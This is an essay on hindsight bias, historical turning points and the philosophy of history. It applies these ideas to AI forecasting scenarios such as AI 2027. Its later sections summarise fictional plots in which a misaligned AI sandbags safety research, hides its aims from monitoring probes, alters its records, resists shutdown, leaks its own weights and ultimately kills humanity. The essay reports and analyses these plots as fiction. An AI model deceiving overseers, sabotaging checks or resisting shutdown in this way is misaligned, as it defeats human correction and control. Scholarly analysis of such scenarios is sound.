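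Learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise a probability. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, the chance of blue on the fifth is 50 percent. If the fifth is blue, a sensible person will raise their estimate of the share of blue balls, to 57 percent on one standard assumption. The students who read of a British victory might similarly have learned something about colonial wars.

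Fischhoff's other two experiments answer this objection, because the students had to set aside whatever they had learned. In one, 80 students read an ending and then had to answer as they would have done without it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher, on average, than uninformed students had. In the other, 94 students estimated how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending gave estimates for that outcome 8.7 points higher than those who had not. The students could not recover the view of someone who does not know the ending, and historians need that view to judge people in the past fairly.

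Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

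Later research supports the effect but suggests it is smaller and less uniform than it appears in these experiments. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to the earlier result once both are on the same scale. With a difference of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than do about 65 percent of people who don't know it.

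Direct repetitions of Fischhoff's second experiment have produced different results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The experiment's obscure wars and anonymous patients may not engage everyone equally. The broader literature makes it unlikely that hindsight bias is an illusion, but a particular reader of a particular history may not have it strongly.

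"Hindsight bias" also covers several effects that need not occur together. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021) reports that people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome they were shown than they had been, yet rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Someone can therefore be surprised by an event and still remember having expected it more than they did.

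Some of the distortion may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025) follows up an experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people's memories of their old estimates shifted even when they had learned the true values only of other, similar objects. Their estimates for new objects also improved. If the bias does come from learning, people canneasily give it up without giving up what they have learned. That would fit the finding in Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect. The review suggests that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

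### Was DeepSeek a Sputnik moment?

Announcements about artificial intelligence let us examine such judgements before anyone knows how they will turn out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed close to the best American ones. Madgula (2025) noted in *All About DeepSeek, the AI Disruptor* that the company's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app on Apple's store. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957.

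Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) explains that "Sputnik moment" refers to America's sudden realisation that it had fallen behind and had to catch up. In January 2025 anyone could see the alarm over DeepSeek's R1. But Sputnik became famous as a turning point partly because of what the United States did next, which included founding NASA in 1958. People who called R1 a Sputnik moment were therefore also predicting that a large response would follow and that historians would trace it back to R1.

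Nearly two years later writers still compare DeepSeek to Sputnik, but they disagree about what the comparison means. In September 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من سبوتنيك إلى ديب سيك* (2026) paired the two in a headline about a second Cold War. In July People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) had rejected the comparison as Cold War thinking but kept the phrase "DeepSeek Moment". Wright (2026), in *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, recalled only a "nervous tremor" in Silicon Valley. In November Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) reported that American podcasts were still using the Sputnik comparison. It added that people had misread the six-million-dollar training figure and that the real cost may have been hundreds of millions. Some of the alarm in January 2025 thus rested on a mistake, though it could still have lasting effects.

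"DeepSeek moment" has meanwhile become a name for a kind of event. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, Liu (2026) asked in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* whether the release was one. A label that applies every year or so describes a trend better than a turning point. But a series also gives its first member a new importance. "R1 was the first DeepSeek moment" is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, and nobody could have written it in January 2025, because "first" implies at least one later DeepSeek moment.

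People can already look for evidence on the separate question of whether R1 changed what followed. One fear at the time was that cheap models would end the huge American spending on computing. Liu reports that Kimi K3 revived doubts about that spending eighteen months later, but that analysts still expected demand for computing power to grow. So far R1 does not seem to have ended the spending. It may have had more effect on which models businesses choose. Wright describes a new DeepSeek tool that could draw more American companies towards Chinese open models, and a historian of that development might well start with R1. The test would be whether those companies would have adopted the models as quickly if DeepSeek had released R1 a year later, or not at all.

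### Was 6 October 2026 one of the biggest days in mathematics?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that one of its unreleased models had produced. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife had long worked on the conjecture, called it "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history" in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) soon repeated the name "Mathocalypse" as a question.

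Aaronson could make part of his judgement at once, because it compares the day with the past. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) summarised the results in *On mass-produced math* four days after the release. OpenAI reported that the model had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent, and 42 percent of the results came with a complete, computer-checked proof. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results good enough to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time of their summary. No earlier day had produced anything like that number of solutions to open problems.

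But mathematicians also judge a result by what it leads to, and Aaronson's comments on that are a forecast. He wrote that hardly anybody had yet understood any of the proofs. Two days later he added that once mathematicians understood the new ideas, they would use them for all sorts of new things, some practical. In ten years somebody could count how many of the 372 results other mathematicians had built on. If they have built on most of them, Aaronson will have been right. If mathematicians mainly remember the day for its effect on their jobs, he will have been right that it was a big day but partly wrong about why.

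The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote on the same day that "we can tell almost nothing" from OpenAI's initial report. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, thought the system might be a step towards general intelligence or might only exploit the fact that computers can check proofs. He and Aaronson disagree less than they seem to, because Aaronson was placing the day in the history of mathematics and Marcus was asking about its place in the history of AI. The day could be a turning point for mathematics and still be a minor episode for AI.

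In September, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier he and many colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped their containment and AI solved famous mathematical problems. He wrote that both had now happened, and complained that people who had once named such signs kept replacing them with new ones. Naming a sign in advance helps guard against hindsight, but only if somebody writes it down, so that nobody can change it later without others noticing. Aaronson was reporting from memory what he and his colleagues used to say, and the people Fischhoff and Beyth asked about Nixon's visits misremembered their own predictions within six months.

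## Can a story about the future contain a turning point?

Aaronson's colleagues had named only a sign to watch for. A scenario writer goes further and describes a whole course of events, often with one month on which the rest depends. Danto thought nobody could know history that way before it happened, and in much of his book he attacks thinkers who believed they did.

In an essay that Haddock quotes, Kant hoped that nature would one day produce somebody able to find the laws of human history, as Kepler and Newton had found those of the planets. Hegel thought that history was the development of spirit towards freedom. Danto called such theories substantive philosophies of history. In a passage quoted in *Interpretation & History*, he says that historians describe a past event by referring to later events that have also happened, whereas these philosophers refer to later events that are still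 to come.

Röttgers (2014), in the German course text *Einführung in die Geschichtsphilosophie*, illustrates the difficulty with a variation on Hegel's formula. If spirit turned back towards unfreedom tomorrow, Hegel would have been right about everything so far, but a later historian could describe the same centuries as an outing that spirit once made to freedom. If spirit then set off for freedom again, the story might be one of indecision.

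Danto compared philosophers of history to prophets, who treat the future as if it had already happened and talk about the present from a position that only later historians will occupy. An astronomer who forecasts next week's moonrise, by contrast, makes no claim about what it will mean to anybody. Danto wrote that a safe way to get historical descriptions of future events is to wait, see what happens and then write a history, but that philosophers of history are too impatient to do this.

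He sharpened the contrast by imagining that we find a detailed and accurate book about the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, down to which private shot a certain sergeant, and learn that somebody wrote it in 1815. A correct map of the 1960 sky among Newton's papers would be less of a mystery, since we know how he could have calculated it. A treasure map drawn before the treasure is buried can be accurate because somebody follows it when burying the treasure. Nobody in 1815 could have calculated the battle or made it happen as written.

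As with the treasure map, some people who write about the future can help to bring it about. Simon (2018), in *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe*, argues that modern histories often had this purpose. Nineteenth-century historians wrote national histories partly to help build the nations, and Jules Michelet took pride in assisting at the birth of France. Marxists told a story that made communism look achievable, and the wish for communism made the story easier to believe. Simon also draws on David Carr, who thinks the philosophers of history used the language of prophecy while trying to steer history. If Carr is right, Danto misjudged what some of them were doing. Their stories were still poor guides to the future, since one person can bury a treasure but a communist society needs the cooperation of millions, many of whom want something else.

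### How strong is Danto's case?

Haddock accepts that to know an event's historical importance we must know what came after it, but he denies that we must therefore live after it. Somebody who somehow knew today what will happen in 2050 would have that knowledge without living later. Danto needs a further argument to rule this person out, and Haddock finds two in the book.

One argument starts from Danto's view that statements about an open future are not yet true. If so, nobody can know them. Haddock replies that Danto assumes, without arguing for it, that the things we state have a tense. A person who said on 10 December 1980 "Argentina will invade the Falkland Islands" may have been making the tenseless claim that Argentina invades the islands at some time after that date. Danto gives no reason why this claim could not have been true already, almost sixteen months before the invasion.

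Danto's other argument is that people can make predictions about themselves false. If we knew what future historians would write about us, we could act differently. Haddock thinks the argument fails in this form, because a person could know about future events without knowing anything about future historians. He rebuilds it using the idea that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister will resign on Friday. The minister reads this and decides to resign on Thursday out of spite, but gets distracted and resigns on Friday. The report was true only by luck, so it was not knowledge.

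The rebuilt argument covers only beliefs that somebody can easily make false, and nobody can make a table of moonrises false. Haddock concludes Danto showed that historical foreknowledge is limited, not that it is impossible. He prefers the slower but fairer method of asking in each case what basis a person has for a claim about the future.

I see no reason to dispute that verdict, but the limit is awkward for scenario writers, who tend to place their decisive moments at choices made by a president or a company's board. Those people can read the scenario, and anyone who writes one as a warning hopes they will do so and prove it wrong.

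### Three ways to take one sentence

A scenario published in 2026 might describe a parliament that votes in March 2029 to let AI companies release new models without outside tests. Five years later, one of those models causes an accident that kills thousands of people. Looking back from 2040, the narrator says of the vote, "This was the month that decided everything." Whether the author has made the prophet's mistake depends on what the author wants readers to believe.

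Inside the story, the narrator's remark is true because the author has fixed the ending. The author is like the man with the treasure map, except that the burying is also fictional. Danto could not object to the narrator's remark, because she speaks after the accident and can use narrative sentences as any historian does. But the remark's truth in the story is not evidence about the real March 2029. If the author had moved the vote to April, the remark would have been just as true of April.

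**As a plain prediction**, the remark commits the author to much more. The vote must take place and go the way the scenario has it, the accident must follow, and nothing in the years between, such as a new law or a war, may take over as the thing that decided matters. Even if each of these four claims has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, all four together have a chance of about 24 percent. The author would also be describing March 2029 in the light of an ending treated as settled, which is what Danto objected to. (An author who writes two endings cannot be predicting both.)

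**As a difference-making claim**, the remark means that later outcomes depend on how the vote goes. The author need not believe that parliament will vote this way, or even that an accident is likely. For an event e and an outcome L, the size of the difference is

D(e) = P(L if e happens) − P(L if e does not)

Let e be the vote to drop outside tests and let L be an AI accident that kills more than a thousand people before the end of 2035. Suppose the author puts the chance of L at 10 percent if parliament drops the tests and at 4 percent if it keeps them. Then D(e) = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the vote raises the chance of such an accident by six percentage points. The estimate could still be right even if no such accident happens by the end of 2035.

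D runs from −1 to 1. It is negative when the event makes the outcome less likely and zero when the event doesn't change the outcome's probability.

Storms are more common after a barometer falls than when it stays steady, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. So for D to measure what an event changes, "if e happens" has to mean that somebody brings e about while leaving its other causes and the rest of the situation alone. Woodward calls this an intervention in his theory of causes.

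Even then, D can be zero for an event that causes the outcome. In an example from Virmajoki's *Frameworks in Historiography*, a person kicks a ball and it rolls, but a second person would have kicked it if the first had not. The first kick made the ball roll, even though the ball would have rolled without it. Similarly, the vote in March 2029 may have a very small D although it leads directly to the accident, if a rival company would have released an equally dangerous model a month later from a country without tests.

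### What can people estimate beforehand?

A surgeon can estimate D from the records of similar patients. Nobody has such records for a vote in 2029, but people can split the estimate into smaller questions and look for evidence on each before the vote. How often have outside testers found serious faults that the company had missed? Would companies have done the tests anyway? How many dangerous models would come from abroad? Nobody will be able to check the estimate directly afterwards, because parliament will have voted only one way.

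The importance that the vote will have for historians in 2040 depends on what actually follows, so we can only guess at it now, and it may differ greatly from D. In a football match, for example, a player takes a penalty with the scores level and ten minutes left. Her team has a 70 percent chance of winning if she scores and a 30 percent chance if she misses, so D is 0.40. She scores, but the other side then scores twice and wins. It is still true that a great deal depended on the kick when she took it, but nobody reporting the match will call it the turning point, unless the report is about how her team threw the game away.

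The match may also have contained a red card and two good saves, each with a D of about the same size. Stories about the future have the same problem. Suppose an outcome requires that five independent steps all succeed, and each has an 80 percent chance. The chance of the outcome is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Seen from the start, the chance of the outcome is 41 percent if any given step succeeds and zero if it fails, so all five steps have the same D, and D gives no basis for choosing one as the turning point.

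The D of each remaining step rises as the story goes on. Once two steps have succeeded, it is 0.64, and when only the last step is left, it is 1. The last step therefore looks decisive, but only because the other four have already succeeded. An author who wants a dramatic scene has a good reason to put it there, but an official who wants to prevent the outcome might do better to look at whichever step is easiest to stop, even though it may be the dullest.

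D is also defined for only one outcome at a time. The vote might have a large effect on the chance of an accident, a small one on unemployment and none on who wins the next war. "Everything" is not an outcome, so the narrator's remark has no D until someone specifies which results count. Similarly, the turning point of the French Second Republic depended on whether the history was about the workers, the president or the vote. A historian chooses among endings that have happened, but the scenario's author has to supply the ending as well as choose what matters, and D doesn't determine either.

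### Explaining the past commits us to possible futures

Virmajoki argues in *Frameworks in Historiography* that the probabilities come from the same source as historians' explanations. He follows Woodward in holding that explaining an event means showing under what conditions it would have turned out differently. To judge that, historians rely on what he calls a framework, a set of factors and principles that supposedly govern how some part of history works.

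His example is the British astronomer Arthur Eddington, who announced in 1919 that starlight bends near the sun as Einstein's theory had predicted. Eddington was a Quaker and a pacifist who wanted to reunite scientists after the war, and he made some unusual choices about which photographs to accept as evidence.

The observation seems to have come in 1919 because of Eddington. The war had damaged relations between British and German scientists, and apparently nobody else was both willing and able to lead an expedition. To say whether it would have come at all without him, historians need a theory of how science works. Falsificationists hold that scientists propose bold theories and then try to refute them, so they would expect somebody else to have tested Einstein's theory before long. A historian who thinks that social and cultural forces determine what scientists accept would imagine a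 different past without Eddington. In terms of D, his effort made a large difference to whether astronomers announced the result in 1919, but its effect on whether they ever announced it depends on the framework.

However, some scholars have argued that the photographs could support different results. If so, a rival might have made the expedition without announcing the result Eddington did. Falsificationists can explain even that case by treating Eddington's selection of evidence as an outside influence. Virmajoki takes this to show that frameworks are hard to refute, because their defenders can usually blame a failure on some other factor.

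A scenario's author also needs assumptions about the present situation and about how its parts affect one another. The author can judge what could happen next using the same principles a historian uses to judge what would have happened without Eddington. Under what Virmajoki calls the put-your-money-where-your-mouth-is principle, anyone who accepts a historical explanation also accepts a set of possible futures. Suppose a historian explains past industrial accidents by the absence of outside inspectors. She ought to expect the vote in March 2029 to make a difference, unless she can explain why AI companies are unlike chemical plants. A colleague who thinks that very complicated systems fail whatever the inspectors do ought to put D close to zero, so the two disagree about the future even if neither has written about it.

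Explaining the past commits a historian to a set of futures, because the same principles lead to different results in different circumstances. She may be committed to very little about any particular future. If she explains the Thirty Years War by the alliances of 1618, her explanation implies almost nothing about 2029, when those circumstances are missing. Virmajoki allows for this, since he holds that a framework yields nothing until somebody adds facts about the situation.

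The University of Turku blog post *Theoretical-Structural Taxonomies in History and Future*, which discusses a book by the historian David Staley, applies the idea to scientific revolutions. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn held that scientists work within a shared paradigm until unsolved problems pile up and a revolution replaces it. Anyone who accepts his account should expect more revolutions in science, without knowing when they will come or which paradigms will replace which. Other philosophers think that the mathematical structure of successful theories survives each change, so they should expect less dramatic change. Both camps could write scenarios, and readers who knew an author's camp would know why the scenario included a revolution.

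The post also explains why such scenarios deserve less trust than histories. Some surviving documents describe what happened in the past, which gives historians fixed points, but no document describes the future in that way. Past events have also often left many traces that historians can check against each other. We could know that something today is evidence of a particular future only if we already knew how one leads to the other. So an author can use a framework to find which futures are consistent with an explanation of the past, but the framework cannot make any of them well supported.

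### What if the future does not continue the story?

Virmajoki's argument assumes that whatever explains the past will also explain the future. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon and Marek Tamm doubt that people still imagine the future that way. In *Historical Futures* (2021), they argue that since the middle of the twentieth century people have come to expect "disconnective" futures, which no longer seem connected to the past. Earlier ideas of progress or decline connected past and future through gradual development. The newer expectations include a climate pushed past a limit into a state that may not support human life, and machines far more intelligent than people.

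Simon had argued in 2018 that no story can contain such a future, because a history needs a subject that readers can recognise from beginning to end, however much it changes. A history of France can run from the Middle Ages to the present because readers can recognise something called France throughout. The grandest stories had humanity as their subject. If machines or altered beings replace humanity, Simon argues, the subject disappears before the end and the story fails. He cites the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would mean "a throwing away of all the previous rules".

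If Simon is right, no story can end with the replacement of humanity, so the vote of March 2029 cannot be a turning point in one. But authors can often choose a wider subject. In a history of life on earth, the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago is one of the turning points, even though the dinosaurs, apart from the birds, disappear partway through. Simon notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. A story about such life could include humanity as an early chapter. Perhaps Simon should have pressed the question of whether human readers could care about the later chapters.

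The philosopher Georg Gangl makes a different objection to Simon and Tamm in *The Future Lasts Forever*, a University of Oulu blog post. He says they confuse how the future is related to the past with how people think it is related. Our expectations may have changed enormously since the eighteenth century, but what happens will still depend on what people did before. Simon and Tamm do say that disconnective futures bear some relation to the past, so Gangl may be objecting to their wording as much as their view. His point still holds for difference-making. Even a machine that ended every human institution would have come from particular companies, laws and experiments, and it would make sense to ask which of them mattered.

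Predictions of a break also usually assume that some trend will continue. Simon and Tamm describe how the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others extend a long exponential rise in computing power until it produces an intelligence greater than ours, after which the future becomes unfathomable. This is a forecast from past trends up to the break, and those who make it are relying on a framework in Virmajoki's sense.

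Simon and Tamm are on stronger ground about what comes after the break. If the old rules really stopped applying, no framework drawn from human history would help anybody estimate how likely one world of superintelligent machines is compared with another. An author can reasonably estimate how a vote on testing would affect the chance of a serious accident within six years. An estimate of how it would affect the state of the galaxy in ten thousand years would have almost nothing behind it. (When they closed their project with *The Opening of Historical Futures* in 2024, Simon and Tamm held that the future cannot be closed while people go on imagining competing versions of it. This too is about what people expect, and it gives no help with the estimate.)

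Simon adds that people can still act on such futures, though now mainly to avoid the worst rather than to bring about the best. They don't need a story with a turning point to do that. If humanity died out, no historian would be left to call March 2029 decisive. But the danger could still have depended on the vote, and people in February 2029 could have had good evidence that it did.

### What a careful author can defend

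The scenario's author can defend the narrator's remark as a difference-making claim after specifying an outcome and a date. The author should also specify the alternative, because "Parliament drops the tests" has a different D if the alternative is the present system than if it is a complete ban on new models. Finally, the author should be ready to say which explanation of past accidents the estimate relies on, so that readers who reject that explanation know how to treat the estimate.

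Such an author can even defend a superlative by listing the decisions she has considered, estimating the D of each for the same outcome from the same date, and reporting that the vote has the highest. Her claim would apply only to the list she made in 2026, and somebody could refute it by adding a decision with a higher D that she had overlooked. A historian in 2040 might accept all her figures and still give the chapter on March 2029 a different title because of what had happened since.

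## How does AI 2027 make one moment decisive?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an American company that builds AI systems able to do its research, and of a ten-member committee that has to decide whether to keep using the best of them. When the committee votes in October 2027, the story splits into two endings. Almost everybody is dead by the end of 2030 in one, and people settle the solar system in the other.

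AI 2027 was written forwards from the present. Its writers asked what would happen next, wrote that period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, many times. They say they had no particular ending in mind, and the one they reached was the one in which humans lose control. They added the other ending afterwards because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland says that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 and that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging.

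### What the committee knows

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. In early 2027 China steals the weights of one of its models, the numbers needed to run a copy. The theft helps the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, close to within two months of OpenBrain. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

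OpenBrain finds signs of this but no proof. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes that monitor its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover while working on unrelated things. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to give false alarms. The safety researchers circulate a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand it.

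In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead. The chief executive suggests a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project adds that the people deciding stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

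In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's interests and charms the government into giving it more and more authority. By 2029 the American and Chinese AIs have persuaded both countries to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will keep the peace. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way of its factories.

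In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. By January 2028 it has an aligned successor whose reasoning is also readable. Superintelligence, far beyond the best humans in every field, arrives in April under the committee's control.

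### What a witness could have written

*AI 2027* looks like a chronicle. Its sections are named after months, and the narrator mostly reports events in the present tense, as if recording them when they happen. But a few sentences could only have been written after the date in their section's heading.

| Sentence | Section | Could a witness have written it then? |
|---|---|---|
| "The committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4." | October 2027 | Yes |
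| "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." | October 2027 | Only the first half, and only a witness who knew Agent-4's aims |
| "Now is the decisive moment to beat China!" | November 2027 | Yes, as a report of what the committee thinks |
| "this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future | December 2027 | No |
| The Vice President "announces the beginning of a new era", and nobody doubts it | November 2028 | Yes, but not that the announcement is correct |

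If we count Agent-4 as having a mind, Danto's Ideal Chronicler, who knows what happens in every mind, could record in October that Agent-4 was hiding its aims. But only Agent-4's later actions show that the fixes failed.

The December sentence is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, because the word "last" depends on what happened in later months. The narrator begins it with "in retrospect". Romulus Augustulus likewise became the last western emperor only because no other followed. People who lived through that December saw it as a time of incredible optimism.

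The narrator's remark also puts the last chance for humans to keep control two months after the vote. In November China's leader, frightened by evidence that the AIs are misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the President agrees. So a historian inside the story might reasonably treat the refusal of the treaty as the turning point. Readers are more likely to choose the committee's vote, because AI 2027 places its branch point there.

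The committee members also have a decisive moment in mind, but they think it will decide the contest with China. Agent-5 has arranged the evidence that makes them confident.

### A tragedy and a comedy, with exceptions

The race ending most resembles a tragedy, one of White's four kinds of plot. The committee makes a choice that looks defensible, given doubtful evidence and a rival two months behind, and that choice causes everyone's death. But a tragedy in White's sense also teaches onlookers about the limits within which people must live, and nobody in this story has time to learn anything. Only the reader knows what is coming. Until mid-2030 most people in the story think alignment is solved, and they have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income.

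The last scene of the race ending is closer to satire. By 2035 the machines have bred human-like creatures, which are to people what corgis are to wolves and which sit in offices approving of everything they see. The same events could be told as a romance with Agent-4 as the hero, since it escapes its makers' control and fills the solar system with laboratories. The narrator concludes that Earth's civilisation has a glorious future "but not with us", and so still speaks as a human after humanity has gone.

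The slowdown ending has the outline of a comedy, because America and China come close to war and then make a treaty that people in both countries celebrate. The reconciliation is partly false, because the American and Chinese AIs have privately agreed to divide the resources of space. In 2030 the Chinese AI helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, which had trusted it, so for the Party the story is a tragedy. The project's summary also calls this part of the ending a committee takeover, since a small group of executives and officials now controls the most powerful AI system and happens to use it fairly well.

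White applied his modes of emplotment to histories, each of which had one ending. *AI 2027* has a single chronicle up to October 2027 and two plots after it, so the mode of the shared months depends on which ending the reader follows. The automation of coding in early 2027 begins a tragedy in one branch and something like a comedy in the other.

### How the second ending makes the vote look larger

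Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the second ending to see what success would look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they started from the same branch point and looked for the course most likely to leave humans in control.

The two endings of AI 2027 are therefore estimates of different things. The race ending describes what would probably follow a vote to continue, while the slowdown ending describes how humans would have kept control, assuming they did. A fair comparison would need an ending that shows the most probable result of a vote to slow down, and AI 2027 does not include one.

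Suppose, for illustration, that humans have a 10 percent chance of keeping control if the committee continues and a 30 percent chance if it slows down. The vote then makes a large difference, 20 percentage points, but humans would probably lose control even after slowing down. A reader who compares the two endings sees failure after one vote and success after the other, as if the difference were 100 points.

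The authors' remarks suggest that they would put the difference far below that. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. He thinks they would all agree that the people in the slowdown ending had no grounds to be very confident. In a July 2026 interview reported by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, which takes OpenBrain about three months in the story.

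The vote also depends on earlier luck. AI 2027 says in a note that it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case the committee would have nothing to vote on. It also leaves the result of the vote largely unexplained. It attributes the decision to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the same leak causes the same outcry in the race ending. The margin is 6–4 in both endings, so two members changing their minds determines whether humanity goes extinct or expands into space. A close vote helps readers to believe that it could have gone either way, but AI 2027 gives no evidence that a real committee would be so evenly divided.

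None of this makes the choice unimportant. AI 2027 says that slowing down is the better choice, though it does not recommend everything else that happens in the slowdown ending. That view is defensible if there is a sizeable difference between the two probabilities, even one much smaller than the endings depict.

### What if Agent-4 refuses to be shut down?

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows how much the vote's decisive role depends on the rest of the plot. It makes two main changes to the original scenario. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. In comments published with the new scenario, Kokotajlo admitted that in the original slowdown ending Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and thought that a real system would probably find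 some way to resist.

Here Agent-4 expects the researchers to catch it. It uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed, and by early October DeepCent's misaligned model is cooperating with a copy of Agent-4. The memo leaks on 10 October, much as before. The government then has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other, but the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its records. In late October the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy of Agent-4.

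That order comes in the same month as the vote that saves humanity in *AI 2027* and goes further, but it settles very little because Agent-4 has already escaped. On 5 November Agent-4 has its weights posted all over the internet, and more than a dozen governments start to use it. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war. The AIs then make a deal that leaves humanity with Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

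A historian looking back on these events might choose the theft as the turning point, although almost nobody knew of it at the time. The shutdown order would then be just one episode, or a measure that came too late. The October decision about whether to keep using Agent-4 is decisive only if the people who switch it off can be sure that it stays off.

Readers cannot tell how much of the new outcome comes from Agent-4's resistance, because the two stories differ in several respects. The new scenario keeps the 2027 dates to avoid changing too many things at once, but it changes both the number of rivals and the model's willingness to fight. Alignment is also slightly easier in this version, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and the AIs are more manipulative.

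The author acknowledges that plotting influenced the result. The treaty at the end could have held, or it could have collapsed and led to a world war. The author chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. The ending also surprisingly resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, including a jointly designed AI to enforce the deal. The author could not say whether that reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

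### A treaty as the turning point

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a different turning point. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* reports Kokotajlo's view that a good course is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it.

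In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander presents the scenario and calls the agreement with China its linchpin. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find almost all the existing ones, and move those into data centres that both can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the ability of the best human experts. AI systems at that level work on alignment under guard for years afterwards.

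*AI 2027* already included an offer of such a treaty, which the President turned down in November 2027, but gave it only a few sentences. Plan A makes the treaty the decisive event, the one White would mark with a capital letter.

The treaty happens because America is wise "by narrative fiat", as Alexander explains, while every other country has to behave believably. That rule makes sense for a plan, which is meant to show what good decisions would achieve, but it also means that the treaty's place in the story is not evidence that a treaty is likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

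They do assert that the treaty would make a difference. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow Plan A, and he thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If both estimates were for the same outcome, Plan A would cut its probability by at least 35 percentage points. The outcomes are not quite the same, so this figure is rough.

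In the scenario, the AIs begin the rapid self-improvement that leads to superintelligence soon after people hand them some powers of government in 2040. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow", and he thinks people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advise it. The year in the title was therefore chosen partly because the story needed an ending.

### What stays when the dates move?

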